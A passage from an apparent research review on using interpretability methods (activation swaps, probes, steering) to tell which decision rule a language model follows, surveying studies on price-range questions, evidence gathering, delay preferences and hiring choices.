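Under take-the-best, the signal is on in item 1 and off in prompt P. Inserting P's value into item 1 makes the network treat attribute 1 as a tie, so the choice depends on attribute 2 and the answer changes to B. This happens even though the model picks A in both original prompts. The signal is also on in prompt Q, so inserting Q's value changes nothing.

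Under the weighted additive rule, attributes 2 to 4 give B a lead of 2.64 in item 1, which outweighs A's 2.20. In prompt Q, the same attributes favor neither option. If Q's subtotal for these attributes replaces item 1's, A keeps its 2.20 and wins, although the model picks B in both original prompts. Tallying gives the same answers here. A source prompt in which only B has attribute 2 would distinguish the two rules, because the weighted sum would favor A by 0.81 while the counts would tie.

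A network may not compute a subtotal. It might instead add all four contributions in one step, and the researcher would then have to swap the contribution of one attribute at a time.

A swap can isolate a quantity in a way that editing the prompt cannot. If the researcher rewrites item 1 so that both options have attribute 1, the blocking signal turns off, but the weighted sum and the count change too. A swap can turn the signal off while the rest of the network still has the information that only A has attribute 1, which no prompt could do.

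Swaps can therefore distinguish rules that agree on every choice. With weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1, the weighted additive rule always makes the same choice as take-the-best. In item 1, it picks A by 8 to 7. The next table shows what each swap into item 1 would do.

| Quantity swapped | With P's value | With Q's value |
|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best's blocking signal | B | A |
| Weighted contribution of attribute 1 | B | B |
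| Weighted subtotal for attributes 2 to 4 | A | A |
| Final weighted sum | A | B |

Only swapping the blocking signal produces B and then A. A location that reliably behaved this way would be evidence for take-the-best, which the model's choices could not provide. The other rows are weaker evidence for the additive rule. Swapping everything the network encodes about attribute 1 would give B both times under take-the-best too, and copying the source's final verdict would give A and then B under any strategy. Swapping a part of the network that does nothing would give A both times, as swapping the subtotal would. Token probabilities can help distinguish these two cases, because A's lead should grow from 1 to 12 with P's subtotal and to 8 with Q's.

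### Four algorithms for a question about prices

In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) were the first to compare candidate algorithms in this way inside a large general-purpose language model. They studied Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA that Stanford researchers had trained to follow instructions. In each prompt, they told Alpaca to say yes only if an item cost between two amounts, such as $1.30 and $8.55, and then gave the item's price. Alpaca answered correctly 85% of the time.

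Wu and colleagues proposed four algorithms that all answer every such question correctly, so Alpaca's correct answers could not show which one it used. The table gives the highest interchange intervention accuracy found at any layer and token, and the approximate accuracy with random directions.

| Algorithm | Quantity swapped | Highest accuracy | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check the lower bound, then the rest | whether the price is above the lower bound | 90% | 50% |
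| Check both bounds separately | the results of both checks | 86% | 50% |
| Measure the distance from the midpoint | the midpoint of the range | 70% | 60% |
| Store the range as a whole | the two bounds | 72% | 60% |

Suppose the base prompt asks whether $9 is between $2 and $7, and the source asks whether $1 is. Both answers are no, because $9 fails only the upper check and $1 fails only the lower one. If the network checks the bounds separately, inserting the source's upper check into the base should change the answer to yes.

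The results favor the two algorithms that check bounds. These two are compatible, because the second only specifies a step that the first leaves open. The network seemed to finish the checks around layer 10, at a position shortly after the price, and later copied the outcomes to the last token of the prompt.

Wu and colleagues also tested whether the locations they found still worked when the prompt changed. One set of directions, learned with a range of $5.49 to $8.49, was 94% accurate on that range and 95% accurate on $2.51 to $5.51. The accuracy of the two-check algorithm fell from 86% to 83% when they put irrelevant text before the instruction or used "True" and "False" as the answers.

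The method reached up to 69% accuracy on a LLaMA network with random weights, although this network could not do the task. Always giving the most common answer would have scored 66%. The accuracy for the random network fell to zero on every test with changed prompts. A respectable score on the original prompts can therefore come from chance structure in a large network.

Alpaca's task is closer to satisficing than to the choices discussed so far, because one item has to pass two thresholds. But the design also applies to choices between products. Wu and colleagues wrote rules that give identical answers, identified a quantity that each rule needs, and tested whether the network behaved as if it contained that quantity.

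### Later work

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) used the price task to test whether such quantities help predict a model's mistakes. They took the quantity's value from a new prompt, inserted it into prompts that Llama-3-8B had answered correctly, and checked whether the answers changed as the algorithm predicted. If the answers did not change as predicted, the model had probably got the new prompt wrong.

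Huang and colleagues compared the swapping method with a probe trained to recognize wrong answers from the activations at the last token. The score is the probability that a method ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one, so .5 is chance. On familiar prompts, the probe scored .96 and the swapping method .91. When the dollar sign was replaced with the Turkish lira sign, the probe fell to .63 and the swapping method only to .86. The probe had apparently relied on information that correlated with mistakes on the familiar prompts but had little to do with how the model compared prices.

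Mueller and colleagues applied distributed alignment search to several newer models. In one of their tasks, multiple-choice science questions, a swap that changes the model's answer may have moved the position of the correct option or only the letter that the model is about to write. To distinguish these, they used pairs of prompts with different positions and different letters. A swap that moves the position should make the model give the letter at that position in the base prompt, while a swap that moves the letter should make it repeat the source's letter. At the best layer, the answer matched the position prediction in 88% of swaps for Gemma-2 2B and 84% for Llama-3.1 8B. A study of product choices faces the same problem and would need similar pairs to distinguish a preference for a product from a tendency to write "A".

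The carried digit was harder to find. Llama-3.1 8B solved 96% of the additions, but the best accuracy for detecting the digit was 65%. The model may add in some other way, or it may encode the digit in a form that the method could not detect.

### Many explanations for one network

An explanation with a perfect score may not be the only one. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three neurons, to compute whether exactly one of two inputs was true. Take-the-best's blocking signal requires the same calculation for a single attribute. The network was small enough for them to test every circuit, meaning every subset of neurons and connections that links inputs to the output.

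In the network, 85 circuits each did the whole task perfectly on their own. These circuits had, on average, more than 500 consistent interpretations each in terms of simple logical steps. Two candidate algorithms tested with interchange interventions both reached perfect accuracy, and together they matched the network in 159 different ways.

Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of perfect matches between algorithms and network rose from 8 to 3,700. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. This gives some hope for language models, which use the same neurons for many tasks, but Méloux and colleagues found no sign that the problem disappears. In a larger network that recognized handwritten digits, one part still had 3,209 valid circuits.

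*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) adds that even if a network and a simpler model agree under all corresponding interventions, this does not necessarily show where in the network each of the simpler model's variables is.

Méloux and colleagues take seriously the view that an explanation can be useful without being unique. If two explanations both predict which product a model will buy and how to change that choice, a user may not care which is correct. This view is less helpful for classifying strategies, where the aim is to find out which of two rules with the same predictions the network uses. Preferring the simplest explanation does not settle the matter either, because many explanations in their experiments were about equally simple.

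### Mappings that do the work themselves

The results also depend on how freely a researcher may define a location. A simple definition is a single direction in the activations. A more flexible method could pass the activations through another neural network, swap part of the output, and convert the result back into activations.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that with no limit on this mapping, any algorithm that solves a task can be matched with perfect accuracy to any network that solves it. The proof assumes that every layer preserves all the information about the prompt, that every answer is reachable from every layer, and that the network has enough room for the algorithm's steps in the right order. Under these conditions, the mapping can compute the algorithm's quantity from the prompt and then select activations that lead to the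 required answer, so the match can be perfect even if the network doesn't contain the algorithm.

If two strategies agree on every choice, researchers using an unrestricted mapping will find both in the same network, so the test can't tell the strategies apart when researchers need it most.

Sutter and colleagues showed that this can happen in practice. They used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which the model should complete with "Juana". With a flexible mapping, an algorithm for this task reached 100% accuracy even in language models with random weights. But accuracy was low when the test sentences contained names not in the training sentences.

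Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem. They also accept that such a network implements the algorithm in a minimal sense, because the mapping gives control over the network's answers. But they argue that a good explanation should also predict what the network will do with new inputs. A complicated mapping fitted to particular prompts is unlikely to do this, while a simple one that matches how the network encodes information is more likely to. This is the main argument for restricting the mapping to directions in the activations and for testing it on new products, new wording and different numbers of attributes.

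A linear method can miss a quantity that the network uses, because some networks encode information in forms that no single direction captures. Failing to find a blocking signal would therefore not rule out take-the-best.

Linear mappings are not completely safe either. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) showed that a linear mapping can connect information that a network does not use to an unrelated part that controls its answer. Suppose an additive network encodes a value s, which is 1 if attribute 1 separates the options and 0 if it does not. Later layers ignore s and choose A when another quantity, t, is positive. In item 1, s is 1 and t is 0.5. A linear mapping may describe the same activations with the coordinates s and t − s. Swapping in prompt P's value of s, which is 0, while holding t − s at −0.5 lowers t to −0.5, and the model picks B. Prompt Q's value of s is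 1, so swapping it in changes nothing and the model still picks A. This is the pattern that seemed to identify take-the-best, but this network adds up all the attributes.

*Parasite Features* tested a rule that no competent model follows, in which male subjects take singular verbs and female subjects take plural ones. A mapping only slightly more flexible than a rotation of the activations still made the subject's gender appear to control the verb in Pythia-1b, a small open model. Ordinary rotations worked less well, although a version of the proof covers them under stricter conditions.

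The same slightly more flexible mapping also seemed to find the carried digit in Llama-3.1 8B, but two checks suggested that it had not. First, the researchers deleted the two directions that the mapping had found, and the model still solved 98.8% of the additions, down from 99.1%. Second, they mapped which activations led to which answers. If a network uses a quantity, its activations for prompts with different values of that quantity should already lie in the regions that produce the corresponding answers. Instead, the activations for the addition prompts differed along one direction, while the answer changed along a perpendicular one.

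Both checks would be useful for a supposed blocking signal. If the signal is real, deleting it should disrupt choices between options that differ on attribute 1. But the deletion check is not conclusive, because networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

### Calibration on networks with a known rule

Researchers can test these methods on networks whose inner workings they already know. Mueller and colleagues trained a network to complete sentences like the one about Juana and Kristi using a circuit they had specified in advance. They then measured how well various methods ranked this circuit's connections above all others, where a perfect ranking scores 1. The best method scored .81, and random rankings scored .44. A method that swaps activations at one connection at a time and measures the effect directly scored only .28. One possible reason is that it tests each connection separately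 and so misses effects that depend on several together. Another is that Mueller and colleagues ran it on fewer examples because it was slow.

A calibration for decision strategies would need one network for each rule, including an additive rule with steep weights. Training a network on take-the-best's choices would not be enough, because the network could learn the steep additive rule instead. Wu and colleagues cite training methods that build a chosen mechanism into a network. One approach is to train on swaps as well as ordinary prompts. Whenever the researcher inserts an "off" value at the location reserved for the blocking signal, the training rewards the network for choosing by the next attribute. For very small networks, researchers can also set the weights by hand, as Geiger and colleagues do for a network that checks whether pairs of inputs match.

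The researcher would then apply the same analysis to every network, without using knowledge of its rule, and count how often it identifies the rule correctly. The set should include a network with random weights and an additive network that computes the blocking signal but does not use it. If the analysis classifies either of these as take-the-best, a similar result for an ordinary language model would be weak evidence that the model uses that rule. Good performance on the whole set would be encouraging but not decisive, because a network built around one rule is probably tidier inside than a model that learned to choose products from ordinary text.

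## Experiments that compare inferred strategies with internal activity

Nobody appears to have run this kind of calibration for decision strategies, but several researchers have estimated a model's attribute weights or beliefs from its choices and then looked for matches inside the network.

### Preferences that move to earlier layers

*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* repeats the self-report experiment by Plunkett and colleagues on an open model, Qwen3-32B. The researchers trained the model only on the choices of 100 characters, not on reports of its decision weights. Training changed only an adapter, a small set of extra parameters added to every layer.

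| Correlation | After 1,000 training steps | After 3,000 training steps |
|---|---|---|
| Learned weights with the characters' true weights | .82 | .92 |
| Reported weights with learned weights | about .25 | .83 |

The model learned to make good choices long before it could report its weights accurately. To find out what had changed inside the model, the researchers removed the adapter from more and more of the 64 layers, starting from either end, and repeated both tasks. If the preferences are stored in particular layers, performance should drop when those layers lose their adapter. The drop came five or six layers earlier in the later version of the model. The researchers suggest that the network can put preferences into words only if it stores them early enough for the layers that produce the words to use them.

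One test of this idea used Qwen3-14B, a 40-layer model that did not learn to report its preference weights when all its layers were trained. Training only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers made its reports much more accurate. Training only later layers did not help, so the improvement came from having the preferences in the early layers, not just from training fewer parameters.

### Shared parts for deciding and reporting

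The researchers then created 32 pairs of models. Both models in a pair learned the same new character from the same data, but one started from the early version of Qwen3-32B and the other from the later version. In every pair, both models learned weights that correlated at least .9 with the true ones. Only the model built on the later version reported its weights accurately.

Attribution patching estimates how much each part of an adapter contributes to a task. The researchers turned the adapter up from zero to full strength in seven steps. At each step, they multiplied each part's output by the effect that a small change in it would have on the answer. This gave them a list of scores for deciding, d, and another for reporting, r, which they compared using the cosine similarity:

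similarity = (d · r) / (|d| |r|)

The similarity is 1 if the same parts matter in the same proportions for both tasks, and 0 if the two lists are unrelated. It averaged .34 for the accurate reporters and .08 for the inaccurate ones. The 95% confidence interval for the difference was .16 to .36. Layer 38 mattered most for reporting in both groups. For deciding, layer 38 mattered most in the accurate reporters and layer 49 in the inaccurate ones.

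Attribution scores are estimates, so the researchers checked them by switching off parts of the adapter. They ranked its weight matrices by importance for one task, kept only the top ones, and measured how much of the adapter's effect on the other task remained. To preserve the same share of the effect, the inaccurate reporters needed 8 to 12 times as many matrices as the accurate ones. This is good evidence that the accurate reporters' choices and reports depend on some of the same stored information.

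The two groups' similarity scores overlapped, so the method works better for groups than for single models. Across the 100 characters in the early version of the model, similarity correlated at only .20 with the accuracy of the reports. In Gemma-4 31B, accurate reports were again associated with preferences in earlier layers, but accuracy did not lag behind the choices during training.

### The untested combination rule

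These experiments locate the preferences in the network but don't test how it combines them. The researchers inferred that the decision process was "close to linear" because the learned weights had a correlation of at least .9 with the true ones, but other decision rules could also produce a correlation that high.

If a model learned only whether more of each attribute is good or bad, and then tallied, a regression on enough of its choices would give five weights of similar size with the right signs. As with the self-reports, the right signs alone are enough for a correlation of about .87 with the true weights, and the correlation exceeds .9 for characters whose true weights are similar in size.

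The single-probabilistic-attribute model described earlier could also pass, because regression recovers nearly the same weights from it as from an additive rule. Counting how often the trained models choose the option with the higher weighted sum would be a better check, since a high enough rate would rule out the single-attribute model.

The attribution scores also do not show whether a network adds up its stored preferences or tallies them, since it could use the same preferences for its choices and reports in either case.

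### Gathering evidence and using it

*Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) studies how people and models collect evidence and use it to make a choice. In its game, one of four buttons shows a red light 90% of the time, and the other three show red or green equally often. The player presses one button per round for 2 to 15 rounds, with some buttons unavailable in some rounds, and then names the biased button. Only this final answer earns or loses points.

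Of the 50 people who took part, 46 completed all 100 games. They found the biased button about 61% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing and 67.8% for the best possible strategy. The best language models did about as well as people.

To find out where players lost accuracy, Guiomar and colleagues calculated how often each player would have been right if they had always given the best answer based on the evidence they had collected. The inference loss is the gap between this rate and the player's actual success rate. The sampling loss, which comes from pressing less useful buttons, is the gap between this rate and 67.8%.

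| Average loss, in percentage points | Sampling | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1.5 | 5.8 |
| Eight models with extended reasoning | 5.1 | 2.9 |
| Reduction from extended reasoning in these models | 3.0 | 10.9 |

People and models therefore reached similar success rates in different ways. The best way to sample in this game is to press whichever available button currently seems most likely to be the biased one. Models with extended reasoning usually identified the most likely button at the end, but pressed it less consistently than people did while sampling. With extended reasoning, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b wrote about 8,000 to 12,000 tokens per sampling round and 2,000 to 5,000 for the final answer, so shorter reasoning does not explain the less consistent sampling.

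### Memory and sharpness

A red light multiplies the odds that the pressed button is the biased one, relative to any other button, by .9/.5 = 1.8. A green light multiplies them by .1/.5 = .2. In log-odds, red adds 0.59 and green subtracts 1.61, so one green light nearly cancels three red ones. A perfect player adds up these amounts for each button.

Guiomar and colleagues fitted a model that lets players depart from perfect addition. Its memory parameter β determines how much the light from round u counts in round t:

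β > 0: weight = exp(−β(t − u))
β = 0: weight = 1
β < 0: weight = exp(β(u − 1))

A player with a positive β gradually forgets earlier lights. At β = .2, a light from five rounds ago counts 37% as much as a new one. If β is negative, the player is stubborn, meaning that later lights get less weight than earlier ones.

The sharpness parameter κ determines how strongly the totals h affect the final answer. Apart from any preference for particular letters, the probabilities follow the softmax formula, with the totals as scores and κ in place of 1/T.

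In one 15-round game, button A showed three reds and one green, C showed five reds and two greens, and B and D each showed one red and one green. The totals are 0.15 for A, −0.28 for C and −1.02 each for B and D, so A is the best answer, but it has only a 44% chance of being right. A player with perfect memory names A 44% of the time at κ = 1, 55% at κ = 1.6 and 30% at κ = 0.25.

For people as a group, β was .08 and κ was 1.7. Extended reasoning usually moved a model's β closer to zero and raised its κ. Across the language models, κ accounted for 63% of the variation in inference loss.

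Guiomar and colleagues checked these parameters by simulating games from each player's fitted values and fitting the model again. They generally recovered the original values, but memory was hard to estimate for players who chose almost at random, because we can't tell how well a player remembers the evidence if it barely affects their choices.

The fitted model also predicted new choices better than a baseline that used only how often each player chose each button, but this baseline is weak because it ignores the evidence. In the game above, gpt-oss-20b's extended reasoning compared the shares of red lights, 3/4 for A and 5/7 for C, instead of adding log-odds. Both rules favor A here, but they can favor different buttons. A button with one red and no greens has a higher share of reds than a button with six reds and one green, but a lower log-odds total (0.59 versus 1.92). Games with choices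 like this could show which rule a model uses.

### The activations of gpt-oss-20b

With extended reasoning, gpt-oss-20b had a β of −.05 and a κ of 1.6. With low reasoning effort, β was −2.3 and κ was .25, so the second light would count only a tenth as much as the first. These low-effort values describe its final answers poorly. A player with those values would find the biased button in little more than 25% of games, but gpt-oss-20b did so in about 46%. One possible reason is that a single β has to fit both button presses and final answers, and each game has many presses but only one final answer.

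Guiomar and colleagues recorded the model's activations in 50 games at each effort level and averaged them over the last five tokens of reasoning in each round. Linear probes predicted the chosen button with an R² above .8. Probes trained at one effort level failed at the other.

They then examined a game in which the evidence shifted from C to A around round 11. For each button, they averaged the activations from when the model chose it, then found which average was closest to the model's activations in each round. With extended reasoning, the activations moved away from C in round 12, passed near B, and stayed closest to A from round 14. With low effort, the activations stayed near C throughout. Both patterns resemble the beliefs that the fitted parameters predict.

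However, the activations may only reflect the letter the model was about to write. One low-effort chain of thought ends with "Return C.", which puts the answer among the last five tokens. The example also uses layer 1 of 24, where activations probably still depend heavily on the words. It seems to come from the 15-round game described above, in which the model pressed A in round 12, B in round 13 and A in the last two rounds. B was the only button available in round 13, and the evidence counted against it. The detour toward B therefore fits the button pressed better than it fits a belief about which button was biased.

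Guiomar and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is correlational and suggest testing it with interventions. Such a test would have to keep the written reasoning fixed, because the text can affect the choice on its own. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), researchers inserted an agent's second-favorite action into its reasoning. That action always became the favorite when the agent's eventual choice had a probability below .7 at that point, and in 62.5% of cases when the probability was .95 or more.

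### Changing the weight of delay

Mráz and Shenk (2026), in *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, changed Qwen3-32B's activations while it chose between money now and money later. They first calculated the difference between the model's average activations for long-term and short-term answers. They then added this vector to the activations or subtracted it, a method called steering.

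Without steering, the model was indifferent when the later amount was about 2.7 times the immediate one, averaged over delays from an hour to ten years. Strong steering toward the short term raised this ratio to 8.3, and strong steering toward the long term lowered it to 1.1. Random vectors of the same size had smaller and less consistent effects.

Steering could have changed the weight of delay or simply made the model more willing to wait. In a simple additive rule, the log-odds of waiting are

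a ln(m) − bt + c

where m is the ratio of the later amount to the immediate one and t is the delay. The model is indifferent when ln(m) = (bt − c)/a. Changing c multiplies the required ratio by the same factor at every delay, while changing b has a larger effect at longer delays. Mráz and Shenk found the largest effects at long delays, which suggests a change in the weight b. But they tested no ratio below 1, so they could have missed some effects at short delays.

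When the required ratio is close to 1, the model takes the larger amount almost regardless of the delay, as it would if it used take-the-best and ranked the amount first. Steering a single weight can therefore produce choices that look like a new strategy. Mráz and Shenk also warn that their vector may contain related ideas, such as urgency or abstraction.

*Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (2025) describes steering vectors built from risk preferences measured in the model's own choices. These vectors changed the model's later behavior more effectively than vectors built from contrasting prompts, but the researchers say the link between the measured preferences and the activations needs further study.

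### Information that is present but not used

The layer where a probe works best may not be the best place to intervene. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) studied short-term and long-term answers in Qwen3-4B. The probes were most accurate in layer 26, at 99.2%, but steering worked best in layers 19 to 22 and only weakly in layer 26. In about half of the cases where the model was given a deadline, it chose an investment that could not pay out by then, mainly because of the order of the options.

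Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Represented but Not Used*, found a similar gap in a simulated online shop. They estimated the value of clicking on each product by simulating 40 continuations of the shopping trip. A linear probe predicted which of two products was better. In 40% to 44% of comparisons, the probe was right and the model preferred the worse product. In only 8% to 13%, the probe was wrong and the model preferred the better product.

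This does not prove that the models had calculated the products' values, since the probe may have done the combining itself. The number of words a product shared with the user's request already predicted its value well.

Steering along the probe's direction had limited and inconsistent effects. Luo and colleagues had more success, especially in later layers, with a direction based on how the activations changed when the value changed. The two directions can differ because the best direction for reading a value is not necessarily the one along which the activations change with that value. A controller that used both directions raised Qwen2.5-32B's average shopping score from .358 to .452, on a scale from 0 to 1.

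Bianco and Shiller (2026), in *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs*, had Gemma-2-9B choose a number from 1 to 3 and earn that many points. Some prompts said that choosing 3 would cause pain, and others that choosing 2 would bring pleasure. A probe separated the two kinds of prompt perfectly from the earliest layers. Yet replacing the last token's activations at layer 15 with the average for either kind did not change the model's preference between 2 and 3. This may be because later layers read the information from earlier tokens.

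*The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* (2026) compares a direction for the model's choice in a game with one for its incentive to make that choice. Because models tend to follow their incentives, the two directions can align even if the network does not use a shared code. Similarly, a direction that seems to encode a weighted sum may only encode the choice, because the sum and the choice usually go together.

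### Attributes of job candidates and students

In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) compared fitted attribute weights with activity inside a network. They estimated how 29 models weighted qualifications and demographic attributes in hiring decisions. In models trained to follow instructions, being female increased a candidate's chances by about as much as an extra year of education, while having a disability reduced them.

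This training increased the advantages for female and Black candidates and the penalty for disabled candidates. In Olmo-3-32B, the attributes' contributions at the final layer changed in the same directions, by 0.27 for gender, 0.44 for race and −0.08 for disability. But the relative sizes of the changes didn't match, because the fitted weights, averaged over ten pairs of models, changed more for gender than for race. This mismatch could come from comparing one model with ten pairs.

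*On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions* (2025) describes an experiment in which Gemma and LLaMA models received student profiles with grades, activities, recommendation letters and a name that suggested the applicant's race. The researchers changed how the models represented race internally and measured the effect on acceptance rates. A study of decision strategies could change the representation of grades instead. If a model follows take-the-best and ranks recommendation letters first, this change should affect its choice between two applicants only when their letters are equally strong.

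### Turning these studies into strategy tests

| Study | What it connects | What a strategy test would add |
|---|---|---|
| *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* | learned weights and their location | models trained on other rules |
| Guiomar and colleagues | fitted beliefs and activations | swaps of the evidence totals, and a rival such as comparing shares |
| Mráz and Shenk | a steering vector and the trade-off between money and delay | a check that the vector changes only the weight of delay |
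| Luo and colleagues | the value of a product and the model's clicks | separate interventions on each attribute |
| Wang and colleagues | fitted weights and contributions in each layer | interventions on pairs of attributes that conflict |

The adapters from the self-report experiment would be a practical starting point. Each single-character adapter needed only 24 training steps, so a researcher could train dozens for each rule with little compute. Numerical attributes would also help, because a network that learned steep weights could not then perfectly imitate take-the-best with a threshold.

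Before the calibration described earlier, the researcher would check that each model follows its rule on new products, including when a difference falls just above or below the threshold.
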